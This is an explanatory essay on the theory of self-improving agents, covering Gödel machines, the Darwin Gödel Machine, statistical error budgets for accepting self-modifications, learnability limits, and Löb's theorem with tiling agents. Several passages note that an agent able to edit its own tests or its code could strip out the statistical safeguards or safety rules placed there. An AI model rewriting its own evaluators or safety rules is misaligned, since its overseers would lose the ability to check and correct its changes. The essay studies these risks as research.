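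A finite test can guarantee correct answers on every input if the checker knows enough about the form of the candidates. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) describes an agent that learns a rule from a teacher who always answers correctly. The rule uses some of a number's last three binary digits and gives yes if an odd number of those digits are 1s. The agent doesn't know which digits matter, so there are eight possible rules. If it asks about 1, 2 and 4, which are 001, 010 and 100 in binary, each answer tells it whether one digit matters. It can then answer correctly for every number without the teacher.

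Three other questions might not be enough. If the agent asks about 3, 5 and 6, the answers for 3 and 5 already determine the answer for 6, and two rules still fit.

The agent can choose its questions well because it knows what the rules look like. Lu proves that no program can work out a sufficient set of questions from the texts of arbitrary programs, even when there are only two. Suppose one program answers no to every number, and the other answers yes to a number t only if some third program halts within t steps. Questions guaranteed to separate the two if they differ would reveal whether the third program ever halts, so a program that could always find such questions would solve the halting problem.

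### Is introspection necessary for lasting improvement?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, suggest that a program can keep improving itself without outside help only if it can describe and simulate itself. They base this on an idea John von Neumann had in the 1940s. He noticed that machines usually build machines simpler than themselves, while living things can have descendants more complex than themselves. He thought that a machine above a critical size could build others at least as complex as itself.

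He also designed a machine that could reproduce. It had a constructor, a copier, a controller and a tape describing all three. The constructor built a new machine from the description, and the copier duplicated the tape for the new machine. The original machine thus used its tape twice, as a quine does with its text.

Zhang and colleagues replace the constructor with a simulator. Their program reconstructs its own text, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified text, which then runs in its place. They conjecture, but don't prove, that only a program that starts with this structure can sustain recursive self-modification, and they call this the introspection threshold.

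The proven results are narrower. One theorem concerns a program that can write anything anywhere in its own code without receiving a copy of that code from outside. To change one part and leave the rest alone, the program has to output the rest correctly, so it must be able to reproduce its entire text. It can't store a complete copy of its text inside itself, so it needs a description of the text and code that expands that description.

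This theorem doesn't prove that lasting improvement requires introspection. An ordinary program can open the file that contains its code, so it doesn't need an internal description of itself. Zhang and colleagues reply that such a program depends on outside support, but they don't prove that this dependence would stop it from improving. A program might also keep improving for a long time while changing only part of itself.

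Another of their theorems is that a program with the introspective structure can turn itself into any other program in a finite number of steps. The proof uses a rule that accepts every change and goes through all possible texts until it reaches the right one. But they define each program as containing its own rule for changing its code, and a program whose rule is to change nothing will always stay the same. So the theorem seems to need someone to choose the rule. It also covers both useless and good programs, so it shows how much a program could change but not that the changes would be improvements. They use Rice's theorem to show that no program can recognise every improvement.

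They conclude that a safety rule that must always hold needs something outside the program to enforce it, because a program that can rewrite any part of its code can also rewrite a rule written there.

From a survey of experiments, Zhang and colleagues conclude that large language models have only "quasi-introspection": partial knowledge of their own abilities, a weak ability to predict their own behaviour, unreliable detection of their own errors, and shallow self-modification. The evidence on prediction is mixed. Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. Song and colleagues tested 21 models and found no sign of such privileged access.

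They suggest that today's models lack introspection partly because a model has no established way to read or control its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They accept that this assessment does not follow from Kleene's theorem and that the survey does not test their theory. Much of their evidence that self-improvement soon stalls comes from experiments published in 2023 and 2024, so it may not apply to newer models.

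### What revision cannot reach

A program could also revise the part of itself that makes the revisions. Lu proves that if every step of this process is computable, no number of rounds will let the program solve problems that no program could solve before.

Suppose a program rewrites itself any number of times, changing its method of rewriting as it goes, and finally picks a program to answer a yes-or-no question. If this process always finishes and the answer is always right, the question is computable, because a single fixed program could simulate the whole process, including every change to the method, and then run the chosen program. The halting problem, for example, therefore remains unsolvable however many times the program rewrites itself.

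The choice of the final program has to be computable too. For any single case of the halting problem, either a program that always answers yes or one that always answers no gives the right answer, but no program can choose correctly between them in every case.

If a program could keep consulting an outside source whose answers no program can compute, it could solve new problems just by passing questions on. But a fixed, finite collection of those answers would not be enough, because an ordinary program could have contained them from the start.

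A program can solve more problems if it never has to declare that it has finished. To guess whether another program halts, it can start with no, run the other program, and switch to yes if that program stops. Its guess changes at most once and is eventually right in every case, but while the guess is no, the program may be unable to tell whether it is final. An upgrade checker could likewise run the current program and the candidate side by side, and approve the candidate for as long as only the candidate has output 1. Its verdict would eventually be right for every pair of programs, including the contrary one, but the agent might not know when it was safe to install the upgrade.

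Lu's theorem does not limit how fast or skilful an agent can become. It concerns whether some program could solve a problem with no limit on time or memory, not whether a particular agent has found such a program or has the time and memory to run it. An agent that found a way to do in one second what used to take it a million years would still be solving the same class of problems.

Lu gives the example of an agent that stores each answer it works out in a table. The range of questions it can answer quickly grows without end, although it could have answered them all slowly from the start. Similarly, the walker who found a faster way to forecast rain wasn't solving a new kind of problem.

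Lu also measured such gains in a simulation. Programs learned rules like the one about binary digits, but with twelve digits, and partway through, some kinds of question became more common. Averaged over the course of learning, a program that continued to revise the order of its questions could be certain of 50% of the answers, compared with 9% for a program that kept its old order. However, a simple standard procedure did slightly better, reaching 53% with much less computation.

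## The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only on proof

No program can approve every improvement and reject everything else, but a program can avoid bad approvals by refusing any rewrite it cannot prove useful. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents a machine designed to follow this rule. It may replace any part of its software, including the part that looks for proofs, but only after proving that making the change now will lead to higher utility than leaving its software alone.

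### The machine and its axioms

The machine starts with two programs that run side by side. One is a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program, even a poor one. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites. It reasons from axioms that describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the contents of memory
- the environment, which may mean only a set of probability distributions that the designers consider possible
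- the utility function, usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life
- the machine's own initial program
- arithmetic, logic and probability theory

The machine can store a complete description of its own program for the same reason that a quine can print itself. Its utility function accounts for the resources used in computing, so a long search for proofs lowers its utility.

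The searcher runs small programs that Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. They build a proof line by line, and can add a line only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what some part of memory currently contains. No proof can therefore include an invalid step. Recording the contents of memory is useful because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to find out what it outputs.

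### One rewrite from start to finish

Schmidhuber mentions a simple environment in which the best policy is to press a lever over and over. Suppose a machine lives for 1,000,000 steps and gets a reward of 1 for every step on which it presses the lever. Its problem solver is AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, which needs a long set-up phase. Here the set-up takes 900,000 steps, so without a rewrite the machine would earn only 100,000. A rewrite could happen like this:

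1. A proof technique writes a candidate program into memory. The candidate would replace all the machine's software with a loop that presses the lever on every step.
2. The technique proves what the machine would earn by running the candidate at step 10,100. Rewriting the software takes 100 steps, so the machine would start pressing at step 10,200 and earn 989,800.
3. It then proves a limit on what the machine could earn otherwise. The searcher would need at least 1,000 more steps to find and check another candidate, and the solver would earn nothing in the meantime. Even a perfect rewrite after that would earn at most 988,900.
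4. It concludes that running the candidate has the higher utility.
5. A checking routine recognises this conclusion and confirms that step 10,100 has not yet passed. It changes a single bit in memory, the switch bit, from 0 to 1, waits until the step has passed, and hands control to the candidate.

Schmidhuber calls the conclusion in step 4 a target theorem. It has the form

u(state at time t₁ with switch bit 1) > u(state at time t₁ with switch bit 0)

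where u is the utility function. The time t₁ has to be slightly in the future because the machine needs time to check the theorem and act on it.

After this rewrite the machine never looks for another proof. Schmidhuber accepts that in such dull environments a machine may do best by deleting most of its software.

If the candidate pressed the lever only on every second step, it would earn 494,900, nearly five times as much as the original solver. To install it, the machine would have to prove both that the candidate beats the original solver and that the searcher is unlikely enough to find something better in time, since waiting might lead to a rewrite worth up to 988,900.

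### What the optimality theorem says

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem assumes that the machine's formal language can express the utility function and that the axioms are consistent. Under these assumptions, whenever the machine rewrites itself after proving a target theorem, starting that rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different rewrite later.

The proof is short because the target theorem already compares rewriting now with leaving the switch bit at 0. If the bit stays at 0, the machine goes on searching, so the utility of leaving it there includes the value of every rewrite the machine might find later. The machine therefore does not rewrite itself for a small gain now if that would mean losing a larger expected gain later.

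The new program can be "globally optimal" without being the best one possible. A better rewrite may exist that the machine cannot prove better from its axioms, or that the searcher would take too long to find. In the lever example, a rewrite that took 50 steps instead of 100 would earn 50 more, but the machine would lose at least 1,000 by looking for it.

The result also depends on the axioms being true, which consistency does not guarantee. Suppose the lever jams after 1,000 presses and a second lever works, but the axioms include neither fact. The machine would prove the same target theorem, install the same loop and press the first lever for the rest of its lifetime, even after it jams. Its original solver might have detected the jam and tried the other lever.

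In the setting that Everitt and colleagues studied, an ideal Bayesian agent could never prove a target theorem from true axioms, because its policy is already the best by its own standards. A Gödel machine can improve because it starts with a poor solver, its computation takes time, and it hasn't yet derived everything that its axioms imply.

People often asked Schmidhuber whether the machine could switch to a bogus utility function that promises enormous rewards. He answered that the machine would first have to prove that the switch was useful according to its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent also keeps its goals because it judges changes by its current utility function.

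Another common question was what stops later rewrites from doing damage. Schmidhuber replies that the target theorem concerns the machine's whole future, so its proof already covers every later rewrite that the present one makes possible. This reply doesn't explain how the machine could prove the theorem. If the new program will also act on proofs, the machine needs some reason to trust proofs that nobody has found yet, and Löb's theorem makes that difficult.

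### Rewrites that the machine will miss

Schmidhuber acknowledges that even a machine with unlimited computing power must ignore some useful rewrites because it can't prove that they are useful, and that one can construct environments in which it never proves any target theorem. He adds that results such as Rice's theorem concern programs with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a machine with a limited life will receive only a limited number. The machine also doesn't have to calculate the exact utility of rewriting or not rewriting, since it only needs to prove which is higher. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the short time the change takes.

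Finding a proof can take far too long even if one exists. At first, the searcher gives longer proof techniques less of its time. In a two-symbol programming language, each extra symbol halves a technique's share. A technique 10 symbols long gets about one step in every thousand, so if it needs 1,000 steps to finish a proof, the searcher will take roughly a million. A technique 100 symbols long gets about one step in 10^30, so a computer performing a billion steps a second would take about 40 trillion years to give it a single step.

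Schmidhuber proves that this search is as fast as the fastest proof technique, apart from a constant factor. For the longer technique that factor is about 10^30, which makes the search very slow. He points out that a Gödel machine can rewrite its searcher, whereas AIXItl can never reduce its own huge constants. But the machine has to find the first such rewrite with the original, slow searcher. Schmidhuber suggests giving the machine useful theorems as extra axioms so that it doesn't have to prove them, but leaves open which theorems to choose.

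The machine also needs an accurate description of itself and its world. Schmidhuber says that uncertainty is no obstacle in principle, because the axioms can include probability theory and even allow for hardware errors. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) agrees, and says the practical difficulty is modelling a complex learning system well enough to prove anything about a change to it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that uses a language model to write code. A new testing tool might help or confuse the program, depending on the model's training, and nobody knows how to write axioms that would settle which.

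Nobody seems to have built a full Gödel machine. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Steunebrink described an actual implementation as ongoing work, two years after he and Schmidhuber published *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes the machine as the theoretical ceiling of work on self-improvement.

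Schmidhuber says that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, people can't do much either. That seems wrong, because programmers improve software all the time without proving that their changes help. They try a change and measure what happens.

### Tests in place of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves itself in this way. It is a coding agent made up of a language model and the Python code that gives the model instructions and tools. The agent can rewrite the Python code but not the model. Zhang and colleagues started with a simple agent with one tool for running commands and another for editing files.

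In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent reads the records of its own test attempts, suggests a new feature and adds it to its code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and keeps it in the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if its score has fallen.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two sets of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems from Python projects, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over a run of about two weeks. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents learned to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

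Keeping weaker agents was useful. The best agent on SWE-bench Verified had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, and a system that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded both. The agents improved less when Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working one. Progress also soon slowed when the original agent made all the changes, which suggests that the agents were getting better at improving themselves as well as at ordinary tasks.

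In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure leading models. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports growing contamination, meaning that models had seen tasks or solutions in training. OpenAI also audited a group of tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about a sixth of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

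These faults matter less when comparing two agents that use the same language model, because both had the same advantage from its training. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which that run did not use, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. The best agent from the Polyglot run scored only slightly higher than the original on SWE-bench, 24.5% compared with 20.0%.

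Some of the measured progress may have been luck. During the Polyglot run, Zhang and colleagues scored agents on up to 50 tasks, and the best one reached 38.0%. On the full set it scored 30.7%, while the original agent's score hardly changed. The top scorer among many agents tested on a few tasks will often be one that happened to suit those tasks.

### A budget for mistakes

Wu and colleagues' statistical Gödel machine is designed to limit the effect of luck. After choosing a candidate, it compares the candidate with the current version on fresh examples and installs the candidate only if the evidence for it is strong enough.

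Using the same standard of evidence for every change would be unsafe over a long life. If a machine tests 100 useless changes and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, it has a 99.4% chance of installing at least one. Wu and colleagues therefore give the machine an error budget for its whole life. With a budget of 5%, the machine can allow an error rate of 5% divided by k(k + 1) on the kth test, which is 2.5% on the first test, 0.83% on the second and 0.42% on the third. These rates never add up to more than 5%.

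They prove that the chance of ever installing a change that is not an improvement is then at most 5%. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so the proof holds even if earlier results influence later proposals. But each test must be valid given everything that came before it, and the measure of success must stay the same.

This guarantee is weaker than Schmidhuber's. The machine compares the candidate only with the current version on a chosen measure, not with the option of waiting. It may also never find an improvement, since a machine that rejected every candidate would satisfy the theorem.

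Wu and colleagues tried the method on an image classifier. The first proposed change was to continue training with a lower learning rate, which makes smaller adjustments. It raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 randomly drawn test images, so the system installed it. The second change had seemed to gain 0.4 points during development but showed no gain on the new draw, so the system kept the current version.

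In a larger experiment, a program chose settings for a numerical method over 40 rounds. When it accepted any change that did well on eight examples, it made at least one bad change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. With the lifetime error budget it made none, and its final success rate was 77.7% instead of 75.8%, but it needed nearly nine times as many comparisons. A plain 5% test for each change also led to no bad changes, did just as well and needed fewer comparisons, so the lifetime budget added nothing useful in this experiment.

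The budget can also halt improvement. Suppose every possible result of a test is at most 1,000 times as likely for a real improvement as for a useless change. A real improvement is then at most 1,000 times as likely to pass the test. This sets no limit at the third test, where a useless change has a 0.42% chance of passing, because 1,000 times that is more than 100%. But by the thousandth test, a real improvement has at most about a 0.005% chance of passing. The limits for all the tests add up to 1,000 × 0.05, so the machine can expect to install at most 50 changes in its whole life. Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this result and note that a machine can avoid the limit by collecting more evidence in later tests.

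The TRUST method in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) allows some mistakes, but limits the expected proportion of accepted updates that reduce performance by more than a chosen amount. Each accepted update lets it relax later tests. For the same share of its error budget, a test can use an error rate of 1% before any updates have been accepted and 10% after nine have.

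They compared five ways of accepting updates to agents based on language models. The agents revised their own instructions, memory and working methods over 30 rounds, on three sets of tasks with two models. The table gives averages over the six combinations of task set and model.

| Rule for accepting an update | Final gain, in points | Accepted updates that were not improvements | Largest fall from a peak, in points |
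|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% | 5.0 |
| Separate test for each update | 22.4 | 1.1% | 0.01 |
| Lifetime error budget, first version | 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| Lifetime error budget, second version | 2.8 | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 0.05 |

The two versions of Wu and colleagues' method accepted only three updates across all the runs. TRUST did much better, but it beat the simple rule of accepting any update that raised the score by only about one point, and the simple rule scored higher in two of the six combinations. TRUST's main benefit was that the agents rarely got worse during the runs.

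Its formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings that Gao and colleagues used, it ensures only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted updates will lose 10 points or more. It also assumes a limit on how much reusing the same test examples can distort the scores, and Gao and colleagues give no way to find that limit from data.

### When an agent outgrows its data

An agent can also go wrong by making itself too flexible. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider a learner that sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 changes sign at most once, so it can separate left from right, but the learner needs degree 2 to put the middle of three points in a class of its own. With degree 19, it can fit any labels on 20 different points, even labels chosen by coin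 toss, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will classify the next point correctly.

Statisticians measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. The VC dimension of polynomials of degree d is d + 1. If a learner raises the degree whenever that improves its fit to the data, each step looks like an improvement, but the VC dimension can grow without limit.

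Wang and colleagues call a family of predictors learnable if, for any accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough to reach them, whatever process generates the examples. They prove that an agent that modifies itself keeps this guarantee if and only if the set of all the predictors it could reach has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each version of the agent separately is not enough. A family with only one predictor has a VC dimension of zero, but an agent that could switch to any such family could end up with any predictor.

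The theorem applies standard learning theory to everything the agent could become. The proposed safeguard is to limit flexibility in advance and accept a change only if it stays within the limit and clearly reduces the error on separate test data. Suppose each measured error rate could be wrong by 1 percentage point. To ensure a real reduction of at least 2 points, the agent should require a measured reduction of 4, because the old rate might be 1 point too high and the new one 1 point too low. If its true error rate starts at 30% and the best rate within the limit is 10%, it can make at most ten such changes.

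An agent that loses the guarantee may still learn. The guarantee covers the worst case, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do far better than worst-case theory predicts. A Bayesian agent can also give some credence to polynomials of every degree and still expect to learn, because it needs to do well only in worlds it considers likely, and model evidence already penalizes needless flexibility.

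The result doesn't contradict Schmidhuber's theorem either. Wang and colleagues' agent changes itself when it can prove an immediate gain in utility, and that utility may include how well it fits past data. A Gödel machine must prove a gain over the rest of its lifetime. If its axioms describe how new data will arise, and its utility depends on predicting them, it has no reason to install a rewrite that merely memorises the old data.

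An agent that can edit its own tests could remove all these statistical safeguards. Wu and colleagues therefore keep the evaluator, the test data and the error budget out of the machine's reach. Wang and colleagues say that the rule for accepting changes must either stay fixed or change only in ways that preserve the limit on flexibility, but they don't claim to have fully solved the problem of protecting the rule itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the rules for choosing parents and keeping agents are fixed. But *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. Schmidhuber's machine can also do this, but only if it first proves that the edit is useful.

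## Agents that must prove their successors trustworthy

A Gödel machine can replace its proof searcher only after showing that it can rely on proofs the new searcher hasn't found yet. Löb's theorem rules out the natural argument, which is that whatever the machine's axioms prove is true, because a consistent machine can't prove this about its own axioms.

### Löb's theorem

Let S be a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □P for "S proves P". The theorem is:

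if S proves □P → P, then S proves P

So S can prove "if P is provable in S, then P is true" only when it can prove P itself. It can do this for 2 + 2 = 4, which is easy to prove. But when S can't prove a claim, it also can't prove that the claim would be true if S proved it.

Martin Löb's answer to Leon Henkin's question about sentences that assert their own provability led to the theorem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) sets out the proof and the conditions it needs. If S proves A, it also proves □A, because checking a proof is mechanical. If S proves both A → B and A, it proves B. S can also prove these two facts about itself. Finally, S must be able to express self-referential sentences, which it can do with a technique like the one that lets a program obtain its own text.

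Suppose S proves □P → P. Let L be the sentence "if S proves L, then P". S can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then S proves "if S proves L, then P". S also proves that it proves L, so it proves P. Therefore □L → □P.
2. Since □P → P, it follows that □L → P.
3. This is exactly what L says, so S has proved L.
4. S therefore also proves □L and, by step 2, P.

Gödel's second theorem follows from the case where P is "0 = 1". If S proved its own consistency, it would prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in S, which amounts to "if 0 = 1 is provable in S, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, S would then prove 0 = 1.

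### An agent that cannot approve its equal

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) shows what this means for an agent that acts only on proof. Suppose an agent operates a dam's gates and may take an action only after proving in S that the action is safe. It considers handing control to a faster successor that also uses S and follows the same rule.

The agent knows that the successor will take an action b only if S proves "b is safe". To prove the handover safe, the agent must prove a general principle that, for every b, if S proves "b is safe", then b is safe. But if S proved this principle, by Löb's theorem it would also prove "b is safe" for every action, including closing all the gates during a flood. If S can also prove that closing the gates is unsafe, S would be inconsistent. So a consistent agent can't prove the principle, and it has to reject the successor.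 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

If the agent approved the successor by working out each of the successor's actions in advance and proving them all safe, it would already have done the successor's thinking. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want an agent to be able to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict, a requirement they call the Vingean principle.

A comment in the discussion *Here’s a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification* distinguishes the Löbian obstacle from the fact that some safe changes have no proof of safety. An agent could tolerate missing a few safe changes, but the Löbian obstacle rules out even the most ordinary successor, a copy of the agent that runs faster.

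*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives simpler cases. A machine builds an assistant that looks for proofs in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved a claim the machine needs. The machine knows that S proves the claim but can't infer that the claim is true, so it can't act on the report until it has checked the whole proof line by line, even though it knows the proof will pass. The machine has the same problem with its own reasoning. It might have a short proof that a very long proof of a claim exists, but it can't accept the claim without writing out the long proof, which it has no time to do.

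An obvious remedy is to give the agent a stronger system than its successor's. Let S₁ be S plus the principle that whatever S proves is true, let S₂ add the same principle about S₁, and so on. An agent that uses S₁₀ can approve a successor that uses S₉, which can approve one that uses S₈. After ten handovers the successor uses plain S and can't approve another like itself. An agent whose system contained every Sₙ could approve a successor at any level, such as one million, but it would have to pick one, and the levels would fall from there. Each successor would also be able to prove less than the one before, even though the goal is self-improvement.

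### Two chains that don't run out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper describes two ways for agents to keep trusting their successors indefinitely. One uses an endless sequence of formal systems, T₀, T₁, T₂, …. Each Tₙ consists of ordinary arithmetic plus the rule that if no number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. Tₙ can check the numbers up to n by calculation, so in practice it can always apply the rule and trust the next system.

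The condition about ZFC keeps the sequence consistent. If ZFC contained a contradiction, the rule would lapse and every system from that point on would be plain arithmetic, which is sound. One could then show that each earlier system was sound, back to T₀. This argument can be carried out in ZFC, so ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent". If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove that by verifying the contradiction, and so would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So T₀ is consistent if ZFC is.

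An agent that starts with T₀ never runs out of successors, but each system is weaker than the one before, because Tₙ can prove that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ can't prove this itself.

The other construction, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same system. The system includes a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. Under its rule of trust, if κ is above zero and the system proves a claim about κ, the claim is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

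Suppose the agent at the dam may act once it has proved that the dam will hold for κ more days. Tomorrow's successor will follow the same rule, so it will act only on a proof that the dam will hold for κ days from then. Today's agent can infer that the dam will hold for κ − 1 days from tomorrow. If it also proves that the dam will hold today, it has proved the κ days it needs and can approve the successor.

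Someone outside the system can see that its theorems are true when κ is 0, and therefore when κ is 1, and so on for every number, so the dam will hold for any finite length of time. The agent can't prove this because it never learns what κ is. The method also suits only goals that can be divided into stretches of time in this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say such techniques only partly address the underlying puzzle.

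Complete self-trust would also be dangerous. In Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox, an agent has to press a button at some point, but on any day it may wait if it can prove that a later version of itself will press the button. It reasons that tomorrow's version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. If it trusts that proof, the button gets pressed in both cases, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button. Löb's theorem blocks the step in which the agent trusts a proof it hasn't seen.

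### Settling for less than truth

Weaver shows that it isn't enough to loosen the licence of the machine with the assistant so that it can act on "S proves that b is safe" as well as on "b is safe". The machine might prove that at least one of these statements holds without proving either one, and then the licence wouldn't let it act. Deleting every mention of provability from what the machine proves doesn't work either. For example, arithmetic proves "if arithmetic proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent", which would become the false statement "if arithmetic is consistent, it is inconsistent".

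Weaver replaces truth with assertibility, which means having a perfect rational justification. The rules let a machine infer "A is assertible" from "A", but there is no general rule for inferring "A" from "A is assertible". The logic is also intuitionistic, so the machine can't assume that every claim either is or isn't assertible. Weaver adds these rules to S, along with an axiom that the system's main axioms are assertible, and proves that the enlarged system can show that all its theorems are assertible.

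A machine that is allowed to act when safety is assertible can therefore accept its assistant's report. It can also handle the case where either b is safe or the system proves that b is safe. If b is safe, then "b is safe" is assertible by the first rule. If the system proves that b is safe, then "b is safe" is assertible because all theorems are.

The machine cannot infer that a statement is true from the fact that it is assertible, which limits what it can prove about a successor. Suppose the successor acts when it proves that an action's safety is assertible. The original machine can then show only that it is assertible that the action's safety is assertible. Each further handover adds a layer. If the machine were allowed to act on ten layers, it could approve only a successor allowed nine, and the limit would again shrink with each handover.

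Weaver proves that if S is sound, the system never declares a false arithmetical claim assertible, however many layers there are. This reassures anyone who already believes that S is sound, but the machine can't prove that it is.

Ahrenbach studies the problem using the logics that philosophers and computer scientists use to describe knowledge and belief. In the usual logic of belief, an agent never believes a contradiction, and it believes that it has the beliefs it has. If the agent can also consider sentences about its own beliefs, Löb's theorem applies to it. The agent believes the claim "if I believe a contradiction, the contradiction is true", because the logic guarantees that the first half is false. By Löb's theorem, it therefore believes a contradiction. The problem is even worse in the usual logic of knowledge, where whatever the agent knows is true. With Löb's theorem, this implies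 that the agent knows everything.

Ahrenbach offers two replacement logics designed to avoid these results. Any such logic has to give up one of the usual principles, and Ahrenbach is unwilling to drop the one that says knowledge implies truth. The new logics may describe people better than the old ones do, but they are less help to an agent that believes only what it can prove from axioms that include arithmetic, because provability in such a system meets Löb's conditions whether or not the designer wants it to.

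Another way out is to compare a successor with the present system without asking whether either is right. *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, an essay by Fallenstein, gives the example of Milawa, a program that checks proofs. A user may replace Milawa's verifier by proving that the new one accepts only theorems that the old one would also have accepted. This proof doesn't require the old theorems to be true. It also doesn't need to cover later replacements, because the user can't change the code that swaps verifiers. The new verifier can be faster, but it can't prove any theorem that the old one couldn't.

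Fallenstein thinks a protected layer might work for a program that helps programmers, but not for an AI that acts in the world. The arrangement treats the agent as separate from its surroundings, and it ties the agent to one design.

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) describes a system in which the protection itself can be changed. The system is a stack of interpreters, programs that run other programs, with a gate between each level and the next. A change must come with a machine-checked proof that it meets the gate's policy, and the policy can be changed only through the gate one level up. In one example, the policy requires that whatever worked before still give the same result. The system accepts a change that makes the expression "(2 3 4)" mean 2 × 3 × 4 and leaves 1 + 2 equal to 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. Under this policy,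 the system could never correct a result that was wrong from the start. The small program that checks the proofs must also be trustworthy from the start.

### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a consistent formal language with enough arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence that means "this sentence is false". Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that a system can come very close to such a definition if it assigns probabilities to sentences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced the result in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), calling it a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

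Their system can talk about its own probabilities, and it obeys this rule:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

If the system gives φ a probability of 0.7, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, or within any narrower range around 0.7. It need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

That small gap is enough to avoid the liar paradox. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is below 0.5". If the probability were below 0.5, the system would be certain of that and would have to give G probability 1. If it were above 0.5, the system would be certain that G was false and would have to give it probability 0. The probability must therefore be exactly 0.5. The system is certain that the probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but assigns a 50% chance that it is below 0.5. A reflective oracle avoids a similar paradox by answering at random.

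The proof shows that such probabilities exist but not how to compute them. Knowing one's own probabilities is also different from trusting them. If the system's probability for G is below 0.5, G is certainly true, so the system would be wrong to defer to that low probability. The condition that Skyrms used to prove the value of evidence requires this kind of deference, so it fails here.

### When an expected-utility maximiser keeps its design

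Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. This removes an obstacle to a probabilistic agent trusting its successors, but it doesn't show that the agent will trust them. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport look for conditions under which it will. They say a design "tiles" if an agent with that design doesn't want to change it, like a tile that repeats across a floor. Causal decision theory doesn't tile, as Newcomb's problem shows.

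Updateless agents judge every choice by their prior. UDT 1.1, one version of updateless decision theory, picks the whole policy with the highest expected utility. The older UDT 1.0 considers one observation at a time and picks the response with the highest expected utility.

The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes only that a policy's expected utility depends on how the agent behaves and not on how it produces that behaviour. Suppose a policy tells a robot to rewire itself with a soldering iron. Another policy has the robot pretend to use the iron and then act just as the rewired robot would have. Both policies have the same expected utility, so the robot never has a reason to prefer the real rewiring. Unlike Everitt and colleagues' theorem, this one covers predictors that respond to what the agent would do, such as the one in the counterfactual mugging.

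Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 decides everything in a single calculation, so the agent has no later decision to trust.

UDT 1.0 makes separate decisions, but it can fail to coordinate them. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, hears that this is the second round, and chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks it presses red in the other round with probability r, the expected value of pressing green is $10(1 − r) and that of pressing red is $5r. When r is above two thirds, it presses red, and it may do so in both rounds. It would then get $5 when it could have had $10, so it would gain by rewriting itself.

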